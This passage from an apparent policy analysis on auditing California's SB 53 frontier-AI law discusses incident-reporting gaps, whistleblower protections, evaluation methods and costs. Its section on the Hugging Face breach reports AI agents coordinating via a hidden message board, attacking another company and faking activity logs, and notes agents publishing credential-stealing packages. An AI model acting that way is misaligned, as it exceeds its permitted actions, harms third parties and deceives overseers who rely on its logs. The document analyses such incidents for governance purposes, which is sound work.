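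Gomez and colleagues propose pooling incidents that occur within a set period and have a common cause, such as a shared model, similar behaviour in different models or the same attacker. Some clusters would be visible only to someone with data from several developers. California's emergency office will receive such data, but its annual public report will be too aggregated and too late to help outsiders spot a pattern.

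Schwab and colleagues found the same three omissions in the rules of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Other fields have shown that wider triggers are workable. For example, the EU's main cybersecurity directive covers incidents that *could* cause severe disruption and requires an early warning within 24 hours.

Auditors can also use the wrong definition of "critical safety incident". The whistleblower chapter has its own, which refers to foundation models of any size and includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage. Gomez and colleagues use that chapter's terms to describe California's incidents, but the reporting duty covers only frontier models.

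### The Hugging Face breach as evidence

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board, 700 of them joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

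That reading is open to challenge. Faking logs looks like deception to subvert monitoring. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which doesn't seem to have been designed to elicit deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. It is harder to tell whether their behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the Act doesn't say how to measure it. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach and might take a different view from the emergency office. For these reasons, the confidence rating for loss of control at the fourth level is low.

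A spokesperson for the office correctly told Mission Local that the Act was never meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. But the Legislature did want prompt information about emerging risks, which surely include hundreds of agents attacking another company, so this was a failure by the Act's own aims.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, but didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

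Public auditors in the United States have a good format for presenting such a result. They divide each finding into four elements, which forces them to separate what happened from why it happened:

| Element | Finding on incident reports |
|---|---|
| Criterion: what should happen | Authorities learn promptly of emerging risks to public safety |
| Condition: what did happen | The emergency office treated the Hugging Face breach as not reportable |
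| Cause | Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, and the fourth depends on a judgement with no agreed measure |
| Effect | The state had to rely on what OpenAI and its invited investigators chose to publish |

A recommendation should address the cause identified in the table. The Institute for Law & AI proposes making certain observable events reportable whenever they occur, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and adding a duty to report near misses. The proposal would fix that cause, but it has no explicit rule for pooling small incidents. A change has political support. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend a broader definition, and OpenAI asked for a stronger law after the breach, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

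### What the evidence can show in December 2026

| Matter | Known by December 2026 | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Only the attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties, and only from large developers | Whether the investigation of the breach will lead to a case |
| Frameworks | Developers have to publish them, so anyone can compare the wording | Whether developers follow them |
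| Incident reports | The emergency office didn't expect one for the Hugging Face breach | How many reports it has received, and how many it should have received |
| Internal-use summaries | Developers must send them in confidence | What they contain, and how thorough the assessments are |
| Whistleblowers | Staff have a legal route to the attorney general | Whether anyone has used it |

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot easily check, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are all exempt from California's public-records law.

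The emergency office and the attorney general must produce yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers from January 2027. The auditor should decide now how to interpret them. For example, if the emergency office reports no incidents, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the office didn't think an attack by 700 agents was reportable.

The whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. "Illusion" is too harsh, because an engineer outside the safety team can still report a breach of the Act under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The engineer has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

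This part of the Act is easier to enforce than the rest for the staff it covers. They can go to court themselves and recover legal fees. Once they show that their report contributed to a dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### One changed assumption

The ratings for loss of control assume that the model in question was a frontier model. The Institute for Law & AI points out that public data doesn't confirm whether OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI would presumably still be a frontier developer because of its other models, but its duties for this one would change:

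| Protection | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Has to cover the model | Need not cover it |
| Incident report | Required if the incident meets the definition | Encouraged, not required |
| Protection for safety staff who report a danger | Applies | Still applies |

The third-level verdict for such a model would drop from "partly" to "no", even though the agents' behaviour was the same. The fourth-level verdict would drop too, since there would be no duty to enforce. Only the whistleblower protection would still apply, because that chapter covers foundation models of any size.

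This assumption will matter more over time because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. The institute expects models below the threshold to outperform today's best ones before long. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

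Auditors should publish at least one test like this for each verdict that depends on an uncertain fact, so that readers can see which fact to check first.

### Standards an audit can borrow

Governments have evaluated laws for decades, so an auditor of AI law doesn't need to invent a method. The European Commission judges EU laws on five criteria, which work for a state law with one small change:

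| Criterion | Question for SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Do officials and the public learn about serious risks that they would otherwise have missed? |
| Efficiency | Could the state get the same information at a lower cost? |
| Relevance | Do the definitions still fit the models that developers are building? |
| Coherence | Does the Act fit with general whistleblower law, the New York and Illinois laws and any federal rules? |
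| EU added value (here, the value of state action) | Does California achieve something that Congress or other states don't? |

On this evidence, SB 53 does worst on effectiveness and possibly relevance. Its coherence with New York's law looks good because New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, but both states therefore share the gaps in that definition.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act makes evaluation a legal duty. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on supervision and governance by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat both reports every four years. It must pay particular attention to matters including the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose and the state of technical standards.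 These are good indicators of whether the law is being carried out, but the Commission will be assessing a law that it proposed and partly enforces. SB 53 has no equivalent, since its yearly reviews cover definitions, incidents and whistleblower reports but not whether SB 53 itself works.

National audit offices are more independent. In a performance audit, they examine whether a public programme is economical, efficient and effective, and they usually have a legal right to see the government's records. Britain's National Audit Office can examine how well the government pursues a policy's objectives, but it is not allowed to question the merits of those objectives. An auditor who marks a risk as "outside aims" applies much the same rule.

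Parliaments have their own version, called post-legislative scrutiny. In the UK, the responsible department normally sends a memorandum on how an Act has worked to a parliamentary committee three to five years after the Act passes, which is a long wait for an AI law. The committee then decides whether to investigate. Elected members can ask whether the law's aims were right, a question audit offices generally avoid.

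*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a scheme specific to AI, can help with the details because it publishes the conditions behind its country ratings. For incident reporting, the conditions include an official channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses and published records of incidents that authorities have handled. California meets the first two, but the Act doesn't explicitly cover near misses, and the first published records aren't due until 2027. Others can easily repeat a checklist like this. The scheme's letter grades are less useful because two countries can earn the same grade by meeting different conditions.

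### Who could do it, and what they need to see

For SB 53, the California State Auditor would be a strong candidate to conduct the audit. It is independent of the agencies it examines, can see their confidential records and takes requests from a legislative committee. It would probably need to hire AI specialists. A university team could assess the textual levels just as well but could not complete the fifth level.

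The auditor would need four kinds of access:

- the emergency office's log of incident reports, with the dates of discovery and filing
- unredacted safety frameworks, which developers must keep for five years
- a sample of developers' internal incident records, to look for events they should have reported
- confidential interviews with staff at the developers and the agencies

The third would require a new legal power or the developers' consent. It is the most important because the state's log contains only what developers chose to report.

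A company that consents to an audit can still limit what it covers. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach, but limited them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to examine whether its safeguards worked or how well it had investigated. Mission Local describes these limits. The researchers could learn a lot about the agents' behaviour, but an audit of legal compliance under the same terms would miss most of what matters. Any audit report should list what the auditors agreed not to examine.

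Independence is difficult because few people know both the law and the technology, and those who do often change employers. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers now works at the California emergency office and another at Anthropic, and that one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, but readers need to know about them. Readers also need to know about advocacy groups' interests. Encode, whose general counsel says mandatory audits could have helped to prevent the breach, co-sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis.

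Auditors should disclose their funding and recent employers, and agree not to take a job with an audited developer for a year or two. Developers and agencies should see a draft and be able to publish a reply, but they should not be able to change the verdicts.

### An acceptable level of risk

SB 53 doesn't state how much risk is acceptable, so there is no standard yet for the audit to use in judging whether the Act is adequate. The Act's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion define which disasters count, but they don't limit how likely such a disaster is allowed to be.

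Other fields have set numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the chance of a single major industrial site having an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. If California adopted that limit for each of five large developers, the combined chance would be at most about 1 in 1,000 a year. Somebody might reasonably argue for a much stricter limit, because an engineered disease could kill far more than 50 people. The Legislature should choose the limit, because the choice is a value judgement. If it doesn't, the auditor can show the verdict under two or three possible limits.

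No one can check such a limit by counting disasters. Ten years without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance was below about 26%. An auditor has to rely on earlier signs, such as near misses, how often safeguards fail in tests and how quickly developers notice an escaped agent. Because near-miss reports are missing, the auditor has little evidence for judging whether the Act is adequate.

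### Counting the costs

A fair audit also includes the law's costs, measured against what would have happened without it. The Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so most of the cost of that work isn't due to SB 53.

Suppose six large developers each spend 4,000 hours a year on the required documents, at $150 an hour. That comes to $3.6 million. If they would have done three-quarters of the work anyway, the Act adds $900,000. If the state spends another $2.1 million on staff, the total is $3 million a year. (All of these figures are invented.)

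The benefits are harder to estimate, but the auditor can work out how large they need to be. A law that costs $3 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. Readers can then decide whether a reduction of that size is plausible. The calculation leaves out deaths and smaller incidents, which would make the law easier to justify, and any delay to useful models, which would make it harder.

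Paperwork is the easiest burden to measure, but it may not be the largest. An auditor should also ask whether any developer has postponed a release, moved work elsewhere or stayed just below a threshold because of the Act. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate these effects, so documents from the time of the decision are better evidence than later interviews.

### When to repeat the audit

The auditor should recheck the first four levels whenever the Legislature amends the Act or a court interprets it. The fifth needs an update each year, after the state's reports come out. The sixth changes slowly, so a full review every three years is probably enough, with an extra one after any serious incident.

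Each round should keep the old table next to the new one and give the reason for every changed verdict, so readers can tell whether the law, the evidence or the auditor's interpretation changed. For SB 53, the first update is due in early 2027, when the state's first reports should show whether the emergency office has received any incident reports.
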